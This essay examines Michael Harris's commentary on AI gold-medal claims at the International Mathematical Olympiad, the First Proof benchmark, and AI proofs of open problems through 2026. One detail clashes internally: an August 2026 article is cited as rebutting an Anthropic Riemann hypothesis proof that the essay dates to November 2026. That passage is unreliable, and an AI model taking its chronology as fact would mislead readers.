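# Michael Harris on the 2025 AI gold-medal claims at the International Mathematical Olympiad

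## The Olympiad results of 2024 and 2025 and how they were checked

Michael Harris is a number theorist at Columbia University who writes Silicon Reckoner, a newsletter on the mechanization of mathematics. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that general-purpose language models, rather than systems built only for mathematics, had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Harris has written only briefly about the Olympiad, as part of a longer argument about how companies test and publicise AI in mathematics and what mathematicians want from a proof.

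### The contest and its medals

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students that began in 1959. Each country sends up to six contestants, all under 20, who sit two 4.5-hour sessions on consecutive days. Each session has three problems, drawn from algebra, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), geometry and number theory. The problems require proofs, some of them pages long, so an answer alone earns few points. Official markers, called coordinators, give each solution up to 7 points, so a perfect total is 42.

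The gold-medal cutoff depends on each year's student results. The IMO's *Results* put it at 29 points in 2024, when 58 of 609 contestants reached it, and at 35 in 2025, when 72 of 630 did. Press figures do not always match the IMO's. Himalaya Times (2025) reported 641 students from 112 countries in 2025, while the IMO lists 630 from 110.

Medal cutoffs vary enough from year to year that the same score can earn different medals. A score of 28, or four complete solutions, was one point short of gold in 2024. It would have won gold in 2021, when the gold cutoff was 24, but only just silver in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had this variation in mind before the 2025 contest when it called medals a "fickle metric" in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. The cutoffs depend only on what is hard for people, which differs from what is hard for AI systems.

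### 2024: a silver-medal score from formal proofs

Google DeepMind's 2024 entry consisted of two specialised systems. AlphaProof searches for proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, which allows a computer to check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 handles geometry by pairing a language model with a rule-based reasoning engine.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof learned. A language model first translated about a million ordinary-language problems into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove these statements, and each proof or disproof that Lean accepted was used to train it for later attempts. Many of the translations were unfaithful to the original problems, but this did not matter because AlphaProof could still learn from proving or disproving them.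 This phase took about 80,000 chip-days on Google's own processors, equivalent to running 4,000 chips for 20 days.

For the contest itself, Lean experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand as soon as the organizers released them. Four of these required an answer as well as a proof ("find all functions such that..."), so the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model, generate hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones and tried to prove the rest. For each problem, it generated a large set of variants, some simpler and some more general, and trained on them until it found a proof of the original.

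That last stage took two to three days for each of problems 1, 2 and 6. Only five students solved problem 6, the hardest that year. AlphaGeometry 2 took 19 seconds to solve problem 4 after receiving its formal statement. Neither system solved problem 3 or problem 5, both in combinatorics. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, marked the four solutions by the IMO's rules and gave each full marks, for a total of 28 points.

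Lean checks every step of the proof, but it does not check whether the formal statement matches the contest problem. For that, the result relied on the experts who translated the problem.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent user of Lean, raised the obvious objection within minutes, in a forum thread that Wieser (2024) opened under the title *IMO results from Google DeepMind*. "Can you claim a silver medal if it took you three days", he asked, adding that the students would also have solved far more problems in three days. He followed this with a smiley and, in his next message, congratulated the team on far outdoing earlier systems. His objection to the comparison with a silver medalist is valid, but it doesn't affect the proofs. Gowers, quoted in Scientific American on the same point, expected the times to fall as the systems became more efficient.

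Other mathematicians in the thread read the proofs and found them very strange. Floris van Doorn pointed out that the solution to problem 2 begins with an induction on the number 12, with the whole argument in the base case and a trivial induction step. Lean accepts this, and van Doorn guessed that human markers would too, but a person explaining the result would not write it this way.

*Nature* published the full method on 12 November 2025, almost sixteen months after the announcement. By then, a different kind of system had achieved a better result.

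### July 2025: two models with 35 points

OpenAI announced first, on 19 July 2025. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the statement by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei. It describes an experimental language model working under the students' conditions, with two sessions of 4.5 hours and no internet access or software tools. The model received the official problem texts and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which a reader has to check. Three former IMO medalists marked each proof independently and agreed unanimously on the scores. The model solved problems 1 to 5 and scored 35.

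Google DeepMind followed on 21 July with the same score on the same five problems. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a version of Gemini also worked in natural language from the official texts and finished within the time limit. IMO coordinators marked its solutions by the criteria they use for students.

Both models scored 35, exactly the gold cutoff. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) notes that only 26 students scored higher. Since 72 students won gold, the other 46 also scored 35. OpenAI's model gave no answer to problem 6, which Wei counted as progress because language models often give a confident wrong answer instead.

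OpenAI's researchers stressed that they had not built their model for the IMO. They credited general-purpose reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) and much more test-time compute (the computing a model uses while it works on an answer). Google was more open about preparing for the contest. Its team had trained the model on theorem-proving data, given it access to a curated collection of good solutions, and included general hints about IMO problems in its instructions.

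| | DeepMind, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what checked the proofs | Lean for problems 1, 2 and 6; Gowers and Myers marked all four | Three former IMO medalists | IMO coordinators |
| Time | 19 seconds for problem 4; two to three days each for the others | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Human preparation | Experts translated the problems into formal language | No translation; general-purpose training, by OpenAI's account | No translation; curated solutions and general hints |
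| Disclosure of method and computing power | Both, in *Nature*, in November 2025 | Outline of the method; no figure for computing | Outline of the method and preparation; no figure for computing |
| Main account | Hubert and colleagues | Willison, quoting OpenAI | Luong and Lockhart |

The 2025 systems overcame Buzzard's objection about time, at least when time is measured in hours, and they needed no human translators. But their proofs are in prose, so a competent reader has to check them, whereas anyone with Lean can confirm AlphaProof's proofs without trusting DeepMind. For five Olympiad problems this is a modest loss, since both companies posted their solutions and many people can read them.

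The computing power is harder to determine. Giving a model the same 4.5 hours as a student means little if the model can run many lines of reasoning at once. OpenAI's Noam Brown told Reuters that his company's model worked this way. He called the computing "very expensive" but would not give a figure, GDN Online reported. The number of chips each model used was not public in July 2025.

Formal methods were still in use in 2025. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, mentions two other companies' results from that year in her Scientific American article *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*. Harmonic, a start-up, posted Lean proofs for five of the six problems, and ByteDance solved four. People still had to write the problems in a form the models could take as input, and the models needed days to solve them.

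### The dispute over timing

The programme in the Australian Maths Trust's *International Mathematical Olympiad 2025* lists the students' exam on 15 and 16 July, marking by the coordinators over the next two days, and the closing ceremony and farewell party on 19 July. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July too, but accounts differ on whether it did so before or after the ceremony.

Someone wrote in forum posts that weekend that, according to a friend, OpenAI had announced its result before the ceremony, despite an IMO request that companies wait a week. Brown said OpenAI had posted at about 6 p.m. local time, after the ceremony. He added that an IMO board member had asked the company to wait until then and that nobody had asked it to wait longer. The better evidence supports Brown on the order of events. In *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer who helped set and mark the 2025 problems, and who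 was angry about the announcement, placed it within an hour of the students receiving their medals. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* also places it after the ceremony and before the party.

It is less clear what the IMO had asked for. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wrote that the IMO Board had originally asked all AI labs to hold their results until independent experts had verified them and the students had received their due acclaim. Willison (2025) quotes Hassabis's statement alongside Brown's in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, a post that shares its title with Google's announcement. Brown said that the IMO had written to OpenAI about two months earlier to offer a formal contest in Lean, and that OpenAI declined and never heard about a natural-language option. Both men may be reporting accurately, since a company outside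 the official arrangement could easily have received a different or vaguer request.

The volunteer's complaint does not depend on the exact hour. The students deserved the attention for much longer than they got it. The first announcement also prompted employees of another AI company to approach the markers with laptops at dinner after the ceremony and ask them to grade its model's solutions on the spot.

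### What the IMO vouched for

Google's announcement includes a statement from Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirming the score of 35 and praising the solutions as clear and precise. It ends with a note that the IMO confirmed that the answers were complete and correct but did not review the system, the process or the underlying model. Dolinar made the same reservation about the AI results in general. In a statement that Riehl quotes, he said the organization "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing, any human involvement and whether the results could be reproduced.

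The volunteer marker went further and objected to the phrase "officially graded", calling such claims "misrepresentations at best". The marker argued that asking a couple of coordinators to verify some solutions is very different from marking through channels endorsed by everyone in charge of setting and coordinating the problems. Google's phrase was "officially graded and certified by IMO coordinators". The IMO's president publicly confirmed the score, so "officially" has some basis, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean, wrongly, that the IMO had supervised the test. The marker also wanted an arbiter outside the companies to set and publish the test conditions.

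Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and himself an IMO gold medalist, had similarly argued on social media that what an AI system can do depends on how one tests it. Riehl gives the example of "best-of-n", a strategy in which models produce several solutions, grade them and submit the strongest. Models often use it, and she compares it to several students working separately and then choosing which paper to hand in. Students who could do that would probably score higher too. The marks on the final proofs would not show whether a model had used such a strategy, so Dolinar's reservation matters more than the argument over who graded the proofs.

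### How hard the problems were

Even if every detail the companies gave is right, the five solved problems show little, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (7 August 2025). The analysis uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 5 is easy for the IMO and 50 is "brutal". He rated Problems 1 to 5 at 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and Problem 6 at 50. An ordinary year has two easy problems, two medium and two hard, and only one other year since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below.

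AI systems had already solved problems rated above 25. In May 2025 Google had reported that Deep Think solved a problem rated 30 from that year's US national olympiad, and the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. The 2025 IMO had no problem rated between 25 and 50, so it didn't test whether the new models could match AlphaProof's best result. Most students also failed to solve Problem 6. Six of the 630 solved it completely, and only 55 others scored any points.

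Epoch AI also looked at the proofs. The models solved Problem 3, the hardest of those they solved, by the obvious approach of substituting prime numbers into the given condition. Problem 1 concerns a triangular array of points and *n* lines that must together pass through all of them. A human solver notices that when *n* is at least 4, one of the lines has to run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves the same problem with one line fewer, so only the case of three lines has to be worked out. Chen makes this reduction in a sentence, while the models took paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributes to a lack of spatial intuition.

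Problem 1 is also where the analysis is weakest. It was the easiest of the six for people, yet no publicly available model solved it when MathArena, a project that tests models on new contest problems, tried them on the 2025 exam. If ratings based on human difficulty predict so poorly which problems models can solve, they cannot fully support the conclusion that the models did nothing new. The MathArena results have also been interpreted differently. Riehl writes that no public model produced a completely correct solution, while Epoch AI credits Gemini 2.5 Pro with solving problem 3, counting the best of four attempts.

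Epoch AI acknowledges that the 2025 models made one real advance, in reliability. Each company had one submission per problem, and the five proofs had no logical gaps and were written in a form that no program could check automatically.

The missing evidence on harder problems came in July 2026, when the Chinese company RedNote (Xiaohongshu) scored 42 out of 42 with its model dots-note-3.0. According to Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, this was the first perfect AI score at the IMO. Huawei reported a perfect score the same week, and seven of the 666 students achieved one. The test conditions were closer to what the 2025 critics had asked for. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), companies received the problems only after the students had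 sat the exam, and had to submit solutions by a deadline for the IMO's organizers to mark. RedNote said the rules barred human intervention during the test.

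## Harris on how AI results are tested, publicised and disclosed

Harris was writing about how to test AI in mathematics before either company announced a gold-medal score. On 23 April 2025 he published the first two questions of his own benchmark, a fixed set of problems for measuring and comparing AI systems. The full list followed on 26 July, five days after Google's announcement. It does not seem to have been a reply to the announcement, since he had begun the list in April and none of his three July posts has the Olympiad in its title.

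### Whose benchmarks?

Harris chose problems that he thought might interest mathematicians for their own sake. He set a deadline in 2026 and promised to replace any problem that someone solved before then, though he considered an early solution unlikely. In August he admitted that he had been thinking about a few of the problems himself.

Unsolved problems make a very different test from an Olympiad paper, whose setters already have solutions and whose scores spread out between 0 and 42. An open problem has no known solution for a model to have seen, and anyone who solves it has produced new mathematics. But a list of such problems is a crude measure. A system that nearly solves every problem scores zero, the same as one that gets nowhere, so it is hard to tell from the scores whether this year's models are better than last year's. Someone also has to check any solution. Epoch AI's *Open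 Problems*, another benchmark of unsolved questions, deals with this by using only problems whose answers a purpose-written program can check.

Harris explained his objections to other benchmarks in an August 2025 post centred on an algebraic geometry conference in Fort Collins, Colorado. There he learned that more than a few of his colleagues were working with AI companies, and that some had helped design benchmarks to the companies' specifications. When he asked them why, one wanted to see "how the sausage is made". Another compared the arrival of AI in mathematics to a bulldozer and thought it better to sit on top of the bulldozer than to stand in its way.

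He called this attitude "progressive defeatism", meaning that people expect an unwelcome change, believe they cannot stop it, and cooperate in the hope of saving some of the values they share. His other example was his own university, Columbia, which had just signed an agreement with the federal government and defended it in similar terms.

Harris's colleagues expected roughly the change that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had described in Forbes as the "San Francisco consensus". On this forecast, programming jobs start to vanish within months, general AI that rivals the best human minds is widespread in three to six years, and superintelligence arrives within ten. Harris noted that the conference meets once a decade, so on this timetable superintelligence would arrive before the next meeting, in 2035. He complained that mathematicians were treating the forecast as settled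 and arranging their work around it, though he did not try to refute it.

The post's evidence is thin, consisting of conversations with unnamed colleagues at one conference. Harris concedes in a footnote that they may have hidden real enthusiasm from him to avoid a harangue. He names no benchmark. Epoch AI, which produces the FrontierMath set of very hard problems, says that OpenAI funded the original version, so company money does pay for such tests. But his objection depends on companies dictating what the tests contain, and funding alone does not establish that.

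The post does not discuss the Olympiad, which would be an awkward case for its argument. Mathematicians have set IMO problems for school students since 1959, long before there were AI companies to specify them. The companies influenced the event's use as an AI test by choosing to enter and deciding how to present their results.

Harris ended the post by saying that he was waiting for mathematicians to come up with their own vision of AI. He soon helped write one, the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) recounts that he and 15 other participants drafted it after a September 2025 workshop in Leiden on the mechanization of mathematics. They released it on 2 June 2026, and more than 2,100 mathematicians had signed it by 11 June. The declaration asserts that mathematicians can choose whether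 and how to use AI, a point that progressive defeatism gives up. It doesn't call for a boycott, and its drafters include some who work with industry labs and others who avoid AI altogether.

### What he wrote about the Olympiad

On 21 February 2026 Harris published a guest post by the applied mathematician Tamara Kolda, *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, and commented directly on the Olympiad in his introduction. He wrote that mathematicians were "finally calling the industry's bluff". For years, he wrote, results on the IMO and "other supposedly representative benchmark tests" had won favourable publicity, which had supported the exaggerated predictions of the San Francisco consensus.

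Harris objects to treating the scores as representative of mathematics and to the predictions people base on them, but he does not dispute the scores themselves here. In the introduction, he assumes without argument that the predictions are exaggerated.

His other direct remark is in "Knowledge Collapse", a June 2026 essay in Boston Review. He writes that a competition once meant for gifted school students has become an event that OpenAI and DeepMind use to publicise their newest systems, and he mentions the 2024 silver and the 2025 gold together. The essay discusses formal proof at length, but it does not describe either result in detail or contrast them. It does not mention that AlphaProof's 2024 proofs were formal while the 2025 proofs were in ordinary prose.

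Harris thinks AI companies want this attention because their industry values mathematics as a trophy. A famous success brings prestige, as the 2024 Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold did for the head of Google DeepMind, and prestige brings in investment. Joshua Grochow, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, describes the sales pitch similarly in *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying* (Allison, 2026). He says the companies present mathematics as the hardest thing there is, so that solving it implies they can solve everything. He also says that the models do produce new mathematics and that nobody can dismiss all of it.

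Harris's own examples in February give no direct evidence that Olympiad publicity worked this way, because none of them is about the IMO. He mentions an article in Nature arguing that language models already have general intelligence, and he complains that editors gave two news stories alternative headlines that missed the point or made AI sound closer to transforming mathematics.

OpenAI's announcement supports Harris better, because it emphasises general-purpose training and so encourages readers to take the score as evidence about AI in general. But some of the coverage in 2025 was unfavourable, which counts against him. Within weeks Epoch AI had argued that the result taught us little, and Emily Riehl's article in Scientific American had a title saying that mathematicians weren't impressed.

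### First Proof

Harris credited the First Proof project with calling the bluff. Mathematicians took ten research questions that they had solved but not published and gave them to AI systems. According to Harvard Gazette (2026), the organizers wanted an independent evaluation because many existing tests came from parties with vested interests. Companies also tended to recast research questions into forms that current systems could answer and software could mark.

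The team had 11 members. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that each question was a lemma, an intermediate result on the way to a larger theorem, from a paper that a member had written but not released. The questions ranged from number theory to numerical linear algebra. The team published them with encrypted answers on 5 February 2026 and released the key on 13 February, which gave companies and anyone else about a week to work on them without seeing the proofs. The rules barred people from contributing mathematical ideas or prodding a model towards a solution.

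Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* contrasted First Proof with earlier AI successes, including Google's 2025 gold-medal score, and noted that none of them was a controlled experiment. This is partly unfair to the Olympiad result, since the problems were new and the contest's own markers graded Google's solutions. But nobody outside the companies controlled how the models ran. The first round of First Proof had the same weakness, because entrants ran their own models and reported what they had done.

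In the team's own tests, publicly available models solved two of the ten problems. Andrew Blumberg, a member of the team, says in Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* (2026) that these were the problems closest to results already in the literature. On his own problem, the models guessed the right formula, but then followed an easier proof of a related result and made small errors. Several models cited papers that do not exist.

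Kolda contributed one of the two solved problems. The models used a technique that her own solution did not, which pleased her, but they gave no source for it. She suspected that they had drawn on a published result only because two different systems had produced such similar answers, and she had to find the source herself.

The companies' internal models did far better. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each claimed to have solved most of the ten problems. Lauren Williams, one of the project's leaders, said the team was "quite impressed".

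For the second round, whose results came out in June 2026, the organizers ran all the tests themselves, accepted only publicly available models and recruited 30 experts to help assess the answers. OpenAI was the only company that agreed to these terms, though three academic groups also did. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five of ten new problems essentially right. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University got six or seven. It used the same ChatGPT model but let it consult a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it was stuck. The scores are ranges because the graders accepted proofs with minor, easily fixed flaws, and some answers were borderline.

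The two rounds used different problems, so the rise from two to six or seven is only a rough measure of progress. But it came within four months, on a test run by mathematicians, so it is hard to attribute the companies' better February results to human help alone. Harris had welcomed First Proof in February as a project the industry did not sponsor, but the second round was not fully independent, because the project's funding by then included unrestricted donations from AI companies as well as money from foundations.

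### Human help and secret training

Harris's objections about disclosure concern these 2026 results, not the Olympiad. The day before his February post, OpenAI released a record of its First Proof attempts. The company wrote that it had run its model with limited human supervision and that staff had "sometimes suggested retrying strategies that appeared fruitful in earlier attempts". Harris quoted the statement in his introduction to Kolda's post and said this human input was strictly against the project's rules.

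Harris is right about the rules. Deciding which half-finished approach deserves another try is a large part of research, and a model that gets this advice has not shown that it can work without it. But OpenAI disclosed the help, and its statement doesn't show how many solutions depended on the advice. A mathematician who wants an assistant might not mind, since they would normally give such a system this sort of advice.

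Harris reports a more serious charge against Google DeepMind. In Boston Review he writes that First Proof criticised both companies' submissions for lack of transparency, and Google DeepMind's especially for "undisclosed human guidance". The accusation is First Proof's, though Harris clearly shares the frustration behind it. His essay doesn't describe the guidance or quote a response from the company, so a reader can't tell from it whether someone supplied a key idea or merely told the model to try again.

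In March 2026 Google DeepMind's system Aletheia proved a theorem in algebraic geometry that Harris considers interesting, and the company presented the proof as completely autonomous. He objects that commercial secrecy and nondisclosure agreements hide how the company trained the system. The article introducing Aletheia had 28 authors, about a quarter of them mathematicians, and Harris asks how much of the system's autonomy depends on the work of unnamed people.

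He has some reason to ask, because in January a firm called Handshake AI had written to his department offering senior researchers $185 to $400 an hour to help train a model to read and summarise scientific papers. The message shows that there is a market for this kind of work, but not that Google DeepMind used such work for Aletheia.

I would separate the two complaints more sharply than Harris does.

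Help during a test changes what the score measures, but help during training doesn't necessarily, since human contestants also have coaches and lose no marks for it. Secrecy about training matters when a company claims that its method is general, because outsiders can't tell how much specialised preparation went into the result.

Neither company's account of the 2025 Olympiad describes anyone guiding a model during the exam, and its two 4.5-hour sessions allowed much less time for guidance than the week First Proof gave. The hints Google disclosed were about IMO problems in general, not a particular solution. Outsiders have to rely on the companies' accounts because the IMO did not validate their methods.

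The complaint about training applies much more strongly to the 2025 results than to AlphaProof, which was described later in a *Nature* paper. Both companies published only outlines of their 2025 methods, so outsiders could not judge how much expert work went into either score or test OpenAI's claim of generality. The 2026 Olympiad had stricter conditions, and by RedNote's account its rules barred human intervention. Those conditions addressed help during the test, but training remained as private as before.

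## Harris on the step from contest problems to research mathematics

The gold-medal scores set off an argument about research mathematics, where nobody has a solution to mark answers against. Harris took up the issue in his June 2026 essay "Knowledge Collapse".

### What people predicted in July 2025

Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician at Brown University, was among the optimists. According to the South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI's AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*, he thought AI was less than a year from helping mathematicians solve open research problems. He reasoned that a model able to solve hard problems in ordinary language could also work with mathematicians, though he was not predicting that it would work alone. Jung was a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, so he had a stake in the result.

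Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, quoted in Willison (2025), called the result immensely impressive but urged caution. Olympiad contestants have an average of 1.5 hours per problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt thought AI might struggle with long contexts, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a shortage of training data, though he allowed that it might soon overcome some or all of these obstacles. He answered "Obviously not" to the question of whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was clearly on the horizon.

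Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were more sceptical in their post *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025). They wrote that many leading mathematicians did well in contests when young, but many did not, and plenty of top scorers became no more than competent researchers. Contest skills were, in their view, sometimes useful in research but far from the most important. They called Eric Schmidt's prediction of world-class AI mathematicians within a year "pure fantasy". By their count, AI had proved only one theorem of middling importance on its own, the Robbins conjecture, in 1996.

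### The syllogism about Go

In his Boston Review essay, Harris writes that versions of the following argument have been going around among mathematicians:

1. People said that no AI would ever solve Go.
2. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, went on to solve it.
3. Go is a game.
4. So is mathematics.
5. Therefore AI will "solve" mathematics too.

"Solve" must have a loose meaning here. AlphaZero plays Go better than any person, but nobody has worked out perfect play, and it is even less clear what it would mean to solve all of mathematics.

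Harris puts the lines into logical symbols to expose the flaw. In a slightly simpler notation than his, let S(x) mean "some AI solves x" and let Γ be the set of games. The first line does no work in the deduction, so the premises are

S(Go), Go ∈ Γ, mathematics ∈ Γ

and the conclusion is S(mathematics). Suppose that AI solves Go and never solves mathematics. All three premises can still be true while the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid. To repair it, one would have to add that whatever AI does to one game it will do to every other:

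for every x in Γ, if S(Go) then S(x).

None of the five lines provides this, and the history of chess is a reason to doubt it. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but the best Go players kept beating every program for most of the next two decades.

Harris also calls the fourth line dubious, although his essay opens with mathematicians who describe their work as play. One of them, Pierre Deligne, chose the career when he learned that he could earn a living by playing. But play in Deligne's sense, unlike Go, doesn't need fixed rules or a point at which someone has won.

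Harris mentions the Olympiad announcements immediately after the syllogism, but he applies his objection only to Go. The same premise is missing from the argument that AI will solve research problems because it solves Olympiad problems and both are mathematics. This argument is better than the one about Go, though, because contests and research both demand proofs and share some techniques.

### Whether the forecast was reasonable anyway

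Harris is right that extrapolation isn't a valid move in a formal system, but on its own this is a weak objection to a forecast, because no forecast follows with certainty from its evidence. A forecaster only needs good reasons to think that contest problems and research mathematics are alike in the ways that matter.

Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist who won a Fields Medal in 2026, thinks contests resemble research in an important way, because they teach people to spend hours on one problem while almost certainly stuck. "If that's not research math, I don't know what is," he said. He was answering the usual objection, given in Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), that contest problems always have answers while a researcher has to accept that a problem may be out of reach. Tsimerman won an IMO gold medal at 15 and had a perfect score a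 year later. At Princeton, his adviser, Peter Sarnak, gave him a series of problems that he mostly failed to solve, so that he would learn what made them hard.

Tsimerman's point is about people and applies only partly to AI. A student who learns to stay with a problem has overcome boredom and discouragement, which don't affect a program. A model has to keep a long chain of reasoning coherent, which Litt listed as a possible obstacle. OpenAI credited its 2025 score partly to letting the model work for longer, so the result was evidence of progress on reasoning that lasts hours. It was little evidence about reasoning that lasts months, and Epoch AI's finding that the five solved problems were fairly easy weakened the evidence further.

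AlphaProof, DeepMind's 2024 system, gave a better reason to take the comparison with Go seriously, because it adapted AlphaZero's training method to Lean. Lean accepts only legal steps and signals when a proof is complete, so formal proof becomes a game with a definite win, which a system can practise millions of times without a human marker. This makes Harris's fourth line much less dubious for formal proof, though it remains dubious for the rest of mathematics, such as deciding which theorems are worth proving.

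In May 2026, within the year Jung had predicted, OpenAI's AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians widely considered the result good enough for a top journal. Harris thought it arguably less interesting than Aletheia's theorem of March and blamed the excitement on Paul Erdős's name and OpenAI's publicity. In September OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, note that the Navier–Stokes proof led to a heated dispute over how much credit belonged to people. Hundreds more solutions to open questions followed in October.

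On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which he built from infinite sums, and implies that the prime numbers are, in a certain sense, distributed as randomly as possible.

The choice of problem matters as much as its difficulty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who points out that sceptics could previously ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. That objection is harder to make this time, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the sign to watch for. Harris himself wrote in June that when mathematicians worry about becoming obsolete, the point of no return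 is often an AI proof of this hypothesis.

Marcus and Davis were therefore wrong to call Schmidt's prediction pure fantasy; if he was early, it was only by months. Litt's caution holds up better, since he was describing what one could conclude in July 2025, and almost nobody foresaw the proof even much later. In August 2026 Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as no closer to a solution than a week before. Yudkowsky says that a week before the announcement forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

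Harris's logic also still holds, because an invalid argument can have a true conclusion. His February description of the industry's predictions as exaggerated has held up much less well, at least for mathematics. Even so, the gold-medal score was weak evidence for what followed. Someone who predicted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 2026 from five Olympiad solutions would have been right without good grounds.

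### Proof and understanding

Harris's second argument would hold even if AI could prove everything. He thinks mathematicians want to understand why a result is true and to share that understanding, and that a correct proof may not let them do so. He quotes William Thurston, a Fields medalist, who wrote that what mathematicians accomplish is "to advance human understanding of mathematics".

His main example is the Four Color Theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof in 1976, after reducing the problem to a long but finite list of cases and using 1,200 hours of computing time on the calculations. Harris writes that nobody seriously doubted the reasoning behind these calculations. But people such as the British mathematician Frank Bonsall were bothered that a reader could not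 reach a personal understanding "if part of the argument is hidden away in a box". Trusting the computer lets a reader accept that every case works without seeing a reason that covers them all.

A more thorough check doesn't solve this problem. In 1998 Thomas Hales completed a proof of Kepler's conjecture, that the usual way of stacking oranges is the most efficient way to pack equal spheres. The proof relied on a program of more than 100,000 lines, and the journal's referees gave up after years of trying to verify it. Hales then led an eleven-year project to translate the proof into a formal language, which confirmed that it was correct. Harris observes that nobody claimed the translation had made anyone wiser, referring to the mathematician Yuri Manin's definition of a good proof as one "that makes us wiser".

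The weak point in this argument is the word "understanding", as Harris admits. Some philosophers he cites equate it with reconstructing the plan behind a proof, others with the ability to reason successfully. On the second account, a system that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis would have a fair claim to understand mathematics. Harris's point about people depends less on a definition, because one can ask whether mathematicians who have read a proof can explain the idea to a colleague or use it on another problem.

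The 2025 Olympiad solutions show the difference on a small scale. Marcus and Davis compared the two companies' proofs for Problem 2, a geometry problem. Google's model gave a classical geometric argument, presumably the kind the setters had in mind. OpenAI's model converted the whole problem into more than 300 lines of algebra. Both proofs earned full marks, though a reader would learn more geometry from Google's. Neither could add much to what mathematicians understand, since the setters already had solutions.

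Tsimerman described the work differently to Quanta Magazine: "The truth-and-beauty stuff is there when you're zoomed out ..." He expects AI to be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years, and he has stopped taking graduate students because the career he would be preparing them for may not exist. He worries that many people who enjoy mathematics for the problem-solving will not want to continue if machines do it better.

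I don't think this refutes Harris, because a mathematician's daily motivation can differ from what the discipline gains. Tsimerman, who helped prove the André–Oort conjecture, explains its central idea as a search for reasons: an unexpected arithmetic phenomenon should have a geometric reason. Harris describes mathematical understanding in almost the same terms, citing Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has an explanation. But Tsimerman's fear is a problem for Harris's hope that people will go on doing mathematics because they like it, since what some of them like is being first to a result.

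### Company motives and the Leiden Declaration

Harris thinks AI companies are after the prestige of a trophy, not understanding. He says they also have a technical motive, because they see mathematics as the purest form of reasoning and therefore as a necessary step towards general AI that they can sell. He quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who foresees people buying intelligence "on a meter", like electricity or water.

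Harris used the Riemann hypothesis to make this case five months before Alpöge's announcement. Some people say that a proof would matter for encryption, which relies on prime numbers. Harris finds this unconvincing because computers have already confirmed the hypothesis far enough for any commercial purpose. He also rules out the prize money as the attraction, since by his estimate Google may have spent more than $1 million on AI every ten minutes in 2025. The remaining attractions are public attention and the pursuit of general AI.

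This is a sensible inference, but Harris has no inside evidence for it, and individual researchers may have other motives. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, Alpöge wrote of losing "a principal guiding light". He also called what he had seen "one dawn across science of something far greater", which fits Harris's view that companies treat the problem as a step toward something else. The two company motives matter when judging the results, because publicity can overstate what a system can do, while a company that wants to sell reasoning needs the reasoning to work.

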